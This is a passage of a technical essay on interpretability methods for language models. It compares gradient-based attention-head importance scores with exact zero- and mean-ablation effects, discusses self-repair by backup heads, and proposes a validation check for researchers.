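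Value biases also don't affect the signed average. Folding a head's constant $c$ into the output bias changes the head's score on each input by $c \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}$, and these changes average to zero. They still affect the average absolute score, because the absolute value of each score is taken before averaging.

### Where the argument stops

The argument for the mean fails for Llama models because they have no output bias. The argument for zero still holds, because it requires only an output matrix. The argument for the mean also doesn't apply to a mean that varies by position, such as the one Wang and colleagues used for IOI, because the output bias adds the same vector at every position.

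Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes the result in a predictable way. If training minimizes the loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights, it stops where each weight's slope is $-\lambda w_{ij}$. The average signed estimate for zero-ablation is then

$$-\mathbb{E}_x\big[a \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(a)\big] = \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2$$

This is positive for every head, but it ranks heads only by the size of their output weights. Training runs also end before every slope reaches zero, and a model trained with dropout minimized a slightly different loss from the one it has once dropout is turned off. Signed averages on the training loss should therefore be small but not exactly zero.

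The choice of data can matter far more. The positive and negative gradients balance over the whole training distribution, but IOI sentences are a tiny part of it, so a head may consistently lower the loss on them and raise it on other text. Even the wording of a task can matter. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) describes a related problem in pruning, where rankings computed on a small dataset are biased toward that dataset.

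The argument also doesn't apply to metrics that training didn't minimize. A name mover head can raise the logit difference on nearly every IOI prompt, which gives it a large signed average. Signed attribution patching is therefore informative with this metric, even though the same average on the training loss would be almost uninformative.

Michel and colleagues used the loss, so their experiments are closer to the case where the signed average is zero. They computed BERT's scores on data from the task they had fine-tuned it for. For the translation model, they used news test sets from 2009 to 2012, so there is less reason to expect its signed averages to be zero.

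### What the absolute value measures

When signed values average to zero, their average absolute value measures their spread. Molchanov and colleagues back their defence of the absolute value with a formula. If $y$ is the product of output and gradient on one example, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, they give

$$\mathbb{E}|y| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

They describe this as proportional to the variance, but the formula contains the standard deviation. The formula also requires $y$ to follow a normal distribution, while they assume only that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution. In the two-name example with a difference of 4, $\sigma$ is 0.53 and the formula gives 0.42, three times the actual 0.14. A few prompts with huge gradients account for most of $\sigma$ but add much less to the average absolute value.

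A survey, *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), calls the use of a first-order estimate "odd", given the argument that the first-order term vanishes, and then repeats this defence. The defence explains why the score carries information, but the score still doesn't estimate the average rise in loss, because the spread can be large even when the average effect is zero, as with head A.

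Squared scores have a similar interpretation. *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (2021) equates the first-order term for a mask with the mean of the per-example gradient, and the second-order term with its variance. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) uses a squared term alongside a first-order one because averaging can weaken the first-order signal. Squaring gives more weight to rare, large gradients than taking absolute values does, though Theis and colleagues found that the two performed similarly when they pruned without a penalty for computation.

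The absolute value or square has to come before the averaging. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) instead computes importance from gradients already averaged over a small batch. If the per-example values are independent, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the expected square of an average over $B$ examples is

$$m^2 + \frac{s^2}{B}$$

Larger batches therefore move the score away from the spread and toward the signed mean. The same thing happens if the code uses one mask variable for a whole batch, because the backward pass sums the examples' signed gradients before the code can take the absolute value of each one.

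Averaging absolute values also counts estimation errors as importance. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 Small on individual IOI inputs and found that the effects varied widely and that gradient estimates added further noise. Suppose a head has no effect, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 prompts, the signed average will typically be about 0.01 from zero, but the average absolute value will be about 0.08, and adding prompts won't reduce it.

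### Heads whose output varies

With signs kept, a mean reference and resampled references give the same average estimate. Absolute values break this equality. Take three heads with an average output of 1 and a metric that rises by exactly as much as the output does. Each listed output is equally common:

| Outputs | Signed, zero | Absolute, zero | Absolute, mean | Absolute, resampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
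| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, −1 | −1 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.78 |

The signed averages for the mean and resampled references, which the table omits, are zero for all three heads. Signed averages therefore can't distinguish the heads under any of these references. When absolute values are averaged instead, both heads with varying outputs score higher than the head with constant output, even when the reference is zero.

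The last head also scores higher with resampled outputs than with the mean, because when its output is 1, the draws of 3 and −1 lie on either side of it and their effects no longer cancel. The head with outputs 3 and −1 scores the same either way, because the draws never fall on both sides of its current output. For normally distributed outputs, the score with resampling is $\sqrt{2}$ times the score with the mean, or about 41% higher. Since the increase differs between heads, switching from the mean to resampled outputs can change their ranking.

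A researcher can avoid this by averaging the signed estimates over draws for each prompt, taking the absolute value of the result, and only then averaging over prompts. This gives the same score as using the mean.

### Cancellation in the true effects

Kramár and colleagues average the true effects and then take the absolute value, but they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. Head A would therefore have a contribution of 0 and a score of 1. Syed and colleagues avoid this mismatch because they also take the absolute value of the true effect on each pair of prompts before averaging.

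Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates to avoid missing heads that matter. Suppose a head's true effects on two pairs are $+3$ and $-1$, which average to 1, but the linear estimates are $+3$ and $-3$. The signed estimates average to 0, so the head appears to have no effect, while their absolute values average to 3. That score is too high, but the exact test that follows would correct it.

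In an appendix, they examine how much the true effects cancel across IOI prompts. Their dataset has 120 pairs built from six names, and the metric is the loss. With $I_n$ for the exact effect of patching a component on pair $n$, they define its cancellation ratio as

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_n I_n\right|}{\sum_n |I_n|}$$

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of $+3$ and $-1$, it is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. Kramár and colleagues report that cancellation is frequent even when effects are measured by exact patching, so gradient errors can't be the cause. The two definitions of importance would therefore often disagree even with unlimited compute. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how many misses the absolute values prevent.

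### What the pruning bound guarantees

Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prune heads with low absolute scores. Their Lemma 4.1 is the limit described earlier on how much masking a set $S$ of heads can raise the loss. Write $I_h$ for a head's average absolute mask gradient, $z_h$ for its averaged value vectors before the output matrix, and $\beta$ for the curvature of the loss with respect to those vectors. The average rise in loss then satisfies

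$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \leq \sum_{h \in S} I_h + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{h \in S} \lVert z_h \rVert^2$$

This is only an upper limit, so a high score doesn't imply that removing the head would raise the average loss. Head A has a score of 1, but removing it leaves the average loss unchanged.

The limit can also fail as stated, because Choi and colleagues define $\beta$ as the curvature at the current activations. For the earlier head that supplies a logit difference of 4, the score is 0.072 on the prompts where the head is right. The limit then equals the earlier second-order estimate of 0.213, but the loss rises by 0.675. A valid proof needs the largest curvature anywhere along the path. For a choice between two answers, the curvature with respect to the logit difference never exceeds ¼, which gives a correct but very loose limit of 2.07.

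Choi and colleagues use this maximum of ¼ in a second version of the bound, but they treat the attention layer's output as if it were the logits, ignoring the later layers that come between them in a real transformer. If those layers multiplied the head's contribution by 10, the curvature would be 100 times as large, and non-linear layers can add more curvature. The lemma also covers only heads in the same layer. Removing heads from several layers changes the outputs of later heads, which the proof doesn't account for.

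They then argue that the curvature term is usually negligible. This assumes that every head's score is at least some fixed multiple, well above zero, of the size of its output. The assumption is most likely to fail for heads with low scores and large outputs, which are pruned because their scores are low.

The argument is weaker still at a stationary point, where the signed first-order effects average to zero and the whole average rise in loss comes from the curvature and higher-order terms. The first sum in the bound is positive only because of the absolute values. Choi and colleagues call the score "conservative by construction" because it counts a prompt where removal would help as if removal would hurt. This makes the score conservative about the first-order effect, but not about the actual loss, which rises by more than nine times the score in the example.

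## When mask-gradient scores part from mean-ablation effects

On a single prompt, a mask-gradient estimate can miss the effect of mean-ablation for only two reasons: it uses the wrong reference activation, and it treats the metric as a straight line. Let $\mu$ be the head's mean output. The true effect is then an exact sum:

$$M(\mu) - M(a) = \underbrace{-a \cdot \nabla M(a)}_{\text{mask-gradient estimate}} + \underbrace{\nabla M(a) \cdot \mu}_{\text{reference gap}} + \underbrace{C}_{\text{curvature error}}$$

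The first two terms add up to the linear estimate with the mean as its reference, and $C$ is the error in that estimate between $a$ and $\mu$. The curvature between $a$ and zero doesn't appear. A score can therefore estimate the effect of zero-ablation accurately and that of mean-ablation poorly, or the reverse.

Most published scores also average absolute values over prompts, which adds a separate step. Write $\hat\Delta(0)$ for the mask-gradient estimate on one prompt and $\Delta$ for the true mean-ablation effect there. Then

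$$\mathbb{E}|\hat\Delta(0)| - |\mathbb{E}\Delta| = \big(\mathbb{E}|\hat\Delta(0)| - \mathbb{E}|\Delta|\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}|\Delta| - |\mathbb{E}\Delta|\big)$$

The first bracket contains the reference gap and the curvature error. The second is never negative, and it would remain even if every estimate were perfect. Suppose the estimates on two prompts are $+4$ and $-4$, and the true effects are $+3$ and $-1$. The score is 4 and the average effect is 1, a difference of 3. Errors in the estimates account for 2 of this, because the estimates have an average absolute value of 4 and the true effects have one of 2. The other 1 comes from taking absolute values before averaging.

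Once the mean is stored, computing the reference gap takes one inner product per head and no further backward pass. The second bracket and $C$ both require the true effect, which takes an exact run for each head and prompt. Because the absolute value comes before the average, the code needs $\mu$ while it still holds each prompt's gradient, so it should either compute the means first or keep the gradients.

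### Five cases on one prompt

The table shows how the sum works out for heads in five situations. Each metric behaves like a loss, so a positive effect means replacing the head makes the model worse.

| Case | Metric | Output | Mean | Mask-gradient estimate | Reference gap | Curvature error | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large constant | $-x$ | 10.5 | 10 | 10.5 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |
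| Offsetting constant | $-x_1 - 2x_2$ | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Saturated metric | $\log(1 + e^{-x})$ | 4 | 2 | 0.072 | −0.036 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Small and centred | $(5 - x)^2$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Cancelling errors | $(5 - x)^2$ | 3 | 1 | 12 | −4 | 4 | 12 |

The head with a large constant gets a score 21 times too high. Almost all of its output is the same on every prompt, and mean-ablation leaves that part in place.

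In the second row, the constant part raises the metric as much as the varying part lowers it, so the mask-gradient score is zero even though the head matters. The mean-referenced estimate is exact for these two rows because their metrics are linear.

On the saturated metric, both linear estimates are too low, as in the earlier example of a head that supplies the whole answer. The estimate with the correct reference is further off, at 0.036 against 0.072 for the mask gradient. The slope is nearly flat there, so changing the reference can't correct the underestimate.

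Mask-gradient scores stay close to mean-ablation effects when a head's output is small and centred. The output's mean is zero, so the two references coincide, and the distance is too short for the curvature to matter much.

### A right answer from a wrong method

In the last row, the two methods agree, so a researcher who validated the mask-gradient score on this head would be satisfied with it. The head contributes 3 toward a target of 5, so the squared error is 4 and its slope is −4. The mask-gradient estimate for removing the head is $3 \times 4 = 12$. Mean-ablation replaces 3 with 1, which raises the error from 4 to 16, also an increase of 12.

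But the score estimates the effect of zero-ablation, which would raise the error by 21, to 25. It is off by 9 for that effect, although it exactly matches the effect of an intervention it doesn't estimate.

Folding the constant 1 from the head into the layer's output bias shows that the match between the two scores was accidental. The model computes the same thing as before, but the head now writes 2 with a mean of 0, and the metric becomes $(4 - x)^2$. Mean-ablation still raises the error by 12, while the mask-gradient estimate drops to 8.

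Switching to the mean as the reference also gives 8. This correction removes one of two opposite errors, which makes the agreement with exact mean-ablation worse. Someone who sees this may well conclude, mistakenly, that zero was the better choice.

Partial cancellation of this kind may be fairly common for losses. The reference gap is negative if a head's constant output helps the model, and the curvature error is positive if the loss curves upward between $a$ and $\mu$, as cross-entropy does when the logits change along a straight line. Non-linear later layers can break this pattern, so the pattern is only a reason for suspicion when a zero-referenced score matches mean-ablation well.

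### Scores that stay too low after averaging

The miss in the offsetting-constant case can disappear when scores are averaged over the clean and corrupted prompts. Head D from the earlier comparison of references has the same outputs as the second row and, up to sign, the same metric. Its score is 0 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted prompt, where its output is $(-2, -1)$. The average score is 2, which equals the average absolute effect of mean-ablation.

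This holds more generally. Suppose the metric is linear, with the same gradient on every prompt, and let $y = a \cdot \nabla M$ be the head's contribution on a prompt. The score is the average of $|y|$, and the average absolute effect of mean-ablation is the average distance of $y$ from its mean $\bar y$. Since $|y - \bar y| \leq |y| + |\bar y|$, and $|\bar y|$ can't exceed the average of $|y|$, the score is always at least half the mean-ablation effect. The effect puts no upper limit on the score, because a head that writes the same output on every prompt can have a score of any size while its mean-ablation effect is zero.

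For heads that rarely fire, the ratio of the score to the mean-ablation effect comes close to its limit of one half. If a head writes 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 10 on the tenth, with a slope of 1, its score and its mean output are both 1. Mean-ablation then changes the metric by 9 on the prompt where the head fires and by 1 on each of the others, for an average of 1.8. Half of that average comes from the prompts where mean-ablation replaced an output of 0 with 1. It is debatable whether that half should count as the head's importance.

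The mask-gradient score can keep missing a head, however much data is used, only if the gradient changes with the prompt. Suppose the metric is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The first entry of the head's output favours "Mary" over "John", and the second strengthens whichever name is right, perhaps by sharpening a later head's attention. The gradient is then $(1, 2)$ when Mary is right and $(-1, 2)$ when John is right. If the head writes $(2, -1)$ and $(-2, -1)$ in those two cases, $a \cdot \nabla M$ is 0 on every prompt. Mean-ablation still lowers the metric by 2 on every prompt, and the mean-referenced score detects this effect.

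### Compensation by later heads

In a real model, unlike in the simple formulas so far, the curvature error also includes the responses of later components, which can be large.

The first known case came from IOI, where backup heads take over when the name movers fail. These backup heads can greatly change the measured effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing all three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

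Backup heads account for only part of the self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally suppress the name that the model is about to predict. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the two heads suppress it less. The backup heads compensate differently, by changing where they attend.

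Compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2. GPT-2 was probably trained with attention dropout, which would encourage spare copies of important heads, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation between layers in models trained without any dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. They resample-ablated each head and compared the fall in the logit with the head's direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, though the repair was incomplete and varied between heads.

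A gradient reflects this compensation only if even an infinitesimal change triggers it. For example, suppose a metric is $p + b$, where $p$ is the output of a main head, normally 1, and $b$ is the output of a later backup head, normally 0. The main head's mean output is 0.5. In one model, the backup responds in proportion to any loss, with $b = 0.8(1 - p)$. In another, it responds only when the main head's output falls below 0.4, with $b = 2\max(0, 0.4 - p)$.

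| Backup's response | Zero, estimate | Zero, true effect | Mean, estimate | Mean, true effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Only below 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the backup responds proportionally, the slope for the main head already includes the backup's effect, and every estimate is exact. If the backup responds only past a threshold, the slope is 1 and the estimate for zero-ablation is five times too large. Mean-ablation then moves the output half as far as zero-ablation but does two and a half times as much damage, because it never activates the backup. Nanda raises a similar possibility for patching, where a replacement may happen to preserve a signal that the head is undamaged. Exact zero- and mean-ablation can therefore give different results for a head even when neither its constant part nor the linear estimate causes the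 difference.

### Is the response proportional?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in real models is mostly proportional. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that accounted for just over half the total effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons' activations by measured amounts and recorded how much various later components contributed to the answer.

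Their scale, the dose, is set by a pair of statements that differ in one fact. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on the other, with midpoint $m$, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

A dose of $+1$ is the intact model, 0 is the midpoint, and $-1$ is the other statement's value. Across this range, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly. Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these moved against the neuron, helping more as its signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$ predicted the results at $\pm\tfrac12$ with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable IOI heads followed the same linear pattern, and all seven moved against the signal.

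If the line extends all the way to the intact model, a gradient taken there includes the compensation. The evidence is decent but indirect. The test included no doses between ½ and 1, so it could have missed a small threshold close to the intact model. The 81 components were also chosen because their weights write words related to truth and falsity, and most of them were not whole heads.

The dose scale is useful even to someone who doubts the law, because it shows how unevenly ordinary ablations treat different prompts. Take the earlier example of a model that tells two inputs apart by activations of 6 and 4. For the input with 6, replacing the activation with the mean of 5 gives a dose of 0, while replacing it with zero gives $-5$, far past the value for the opposite input. Mean-ablation can also give large doses. If another pair has activations of 5.1 and 4.9 and the mean over the whole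 dataset is 5.5, the dose for the input with 5.1 is $+5$, which makes the original signal five times as strong. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off beyond $-1$. Zero-ablation often gives doses in that range, where a slope measured at the intact model reveals little about how much the later components will compensate.

### The backup head's own score

The main head's mask-gradient score can include the compensation even when the backup head doesn't get a high score of its own. In the proportional example, the main head's slope is correct, but the backup writes 0 in the intact model, so its mask-gradient score is 0. A head that always writes 0 and feeds into the same sum would have the same output, gradient and score. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves more generally that no score built from a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always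 tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

The paper also measured the severity of this problem on IOI by how often a known backup head scores above another head. With random scores, this would happen half the time.

| Score | Share of pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| Exact ablation of one head | 0.603 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.650 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Gradient after removing the name movers | 0.767 |
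| Growth in a gradient score after removing them | 0.938 |
| Growth in the exact effect after removing them | 0.941 |

The zero-referenced estimate in the second row is barely informative. Gradients themselves aren't the problem, because in the fifth row, a gradient score computed twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, does almost as well as hundreds of exact ablations. But the researcher has to know beforehand which heads to remove. When the researchers instead tried sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the exact version of the method fell to 0.40.

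These numbers bear on Nanda's argument that the linear approximation is "a feature not a bug" when it flags a backup head that exact patching misses. That is a fair point for an exploratory tool, because a researcher looking for the parts of a circuit would want to know about such a head.

The objection is that this flag is unreliable, since it appears only if the head's slope happens to be large where the gradient is taken. For most backup heads the slope evidently isn't large there, or the second row would show better results. Under a zero reference, a head that writes the same vector on every prompt also gets a large score with a small exact effect, so the researcher can't distinguish it from a redundant head without checking the mean-referenced score as well.

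### Comparisons with mean-ablation

There appears to be no published study that ranks the heads of one model by the mask-gradient score and by exact mean-ablation and compares the two lists. The closest is by Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*. Ye trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads, to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and tested them on lists longer than any in training. For each of the 16 heads and 4 MLPs, Ye compared a gradient score with the loss of accuracy under both kinds of ablation. The table gives the average rank correlations over nine models for reversal and ten for sorting:

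| Task | With mean-ablation | With zero-ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 0.34 |

For sorting, the correlation with mean-ablation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 between models that differed only in their random seed.

The gradient score here, though, is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a head's value and output weights, not the mask gradient. The gradient is never multiplied by the weights or by the head's output, so a head whose output is near zero can still get a high score. The gradients are also computed over whole batches, so opposite signs on different examples cancel before the size is measured. The low figures for sorting therefore don't show that mask-gradient scores fail.

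The comparison between columns does carry over. Switching from mean- to zero-ablation changed the correlations very little, so the choice of reference can't be the main reason for the failure on sorting. Ye attributes the failure to redundancy. Ablating high-gradient heads in the early layers one at a time lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye's figure of a fourteenfold excess compares a single head with a whole group. The ten sorting models had 35 such heads in total, an average of 3.5 each, so the separate effects would add up to about 11 points and the excess is closer to fourfold, which is still a lot of hidden dependence.

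Two earlier results suggest roughly what a direct comparison on IOI in GPT-2 Small would find. Zhang and Wang's median error for linear estimates of zero-ablation was 13%, so the mask gradient should track exact zero-ablation reasonably well for typical heads. In Li and Janson's exact ablations, the zero-ablation ranking was the outlier. If both results hold for the heads near the top, the reference gap would cause more of the disagreement than curvature does. Neither paper reports how much the top-ranked heads under zero- and mean-ablation overlap, but someone with a single GPU could measure this on GPT-2 Small with a few thousand runs.

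### A check to run

Papers still tend to present the score without stating a baseline. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applies the score to a model with 66 billion parameters and describes it as the model's expected sensitivity to a head. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) interprets the score's sign as showing whether scaling up the head would raise or lower the loss. Both descriptions are accurate, but they mislead readers who take the resulting ranking as a list of the heads whose information the model needs. A short check can guard against this misreading.

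1. Write down the metric, the reference activation and the set of inputs behind any mean. Say whether the mean varies by position and whether the software has folded the value biases.
2. Run the reference inputs once and store each head's mean output.
3. Run one forward and one backward pass per prompt. For every head, compute $-a \cdot \nabla M$ and $\nabla M \cdot \mu$. The first is the zero-referenced estimate, and the sum of the two is the mean-referenced one. Keep both the signed average and the average absolute value of each.
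4. Rank the heads both ways and pick a cut-off, such as the top 20.
5. Run exact mean-ablation on every head that makes only one of the two lists, on those a few places either side of the cut-off, and on any other head whose rank changes a lot.
6. Do the same for a random sample of the remaining heads.

The sixth step is still necessary when the two rankings agree. Both use the same gradient, so a saturated metric lowers both scores, and a threshold in a later head makes both inaccurate. Agreement shows that the reference makes little difference to the ranking, but it is not evidence about curvature. The sample should be random because errors on the highest-scoring heads predict errors on the rest poorly, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tried to use one to correct the other.

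The check is hardly worth doing for GPT-2 Small, since it is practical to run exact mean-ablation on all 144 heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, testing 60 flagged heads and 40 random ones would take about a tenth of the runs needed for all 1,024. If the exact effects in the random sample are much larger than their estimates, the gradient is a poor filter for that metric, and the remaining compute should go to more exact runs or to a metric that saturates less, such as the logit difference.

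Mean-ablating all the heads that passed the check together, then repeating the third step on the altered model, can also reveal backup heads. A backup that wrote almost nothing before should now have a much higher score. This takes one more forward and backward pass per prompt. Exact ablations of the heads whose scores rose fastest, with the first group still ablated, can then confirm which of them the model now relies on.
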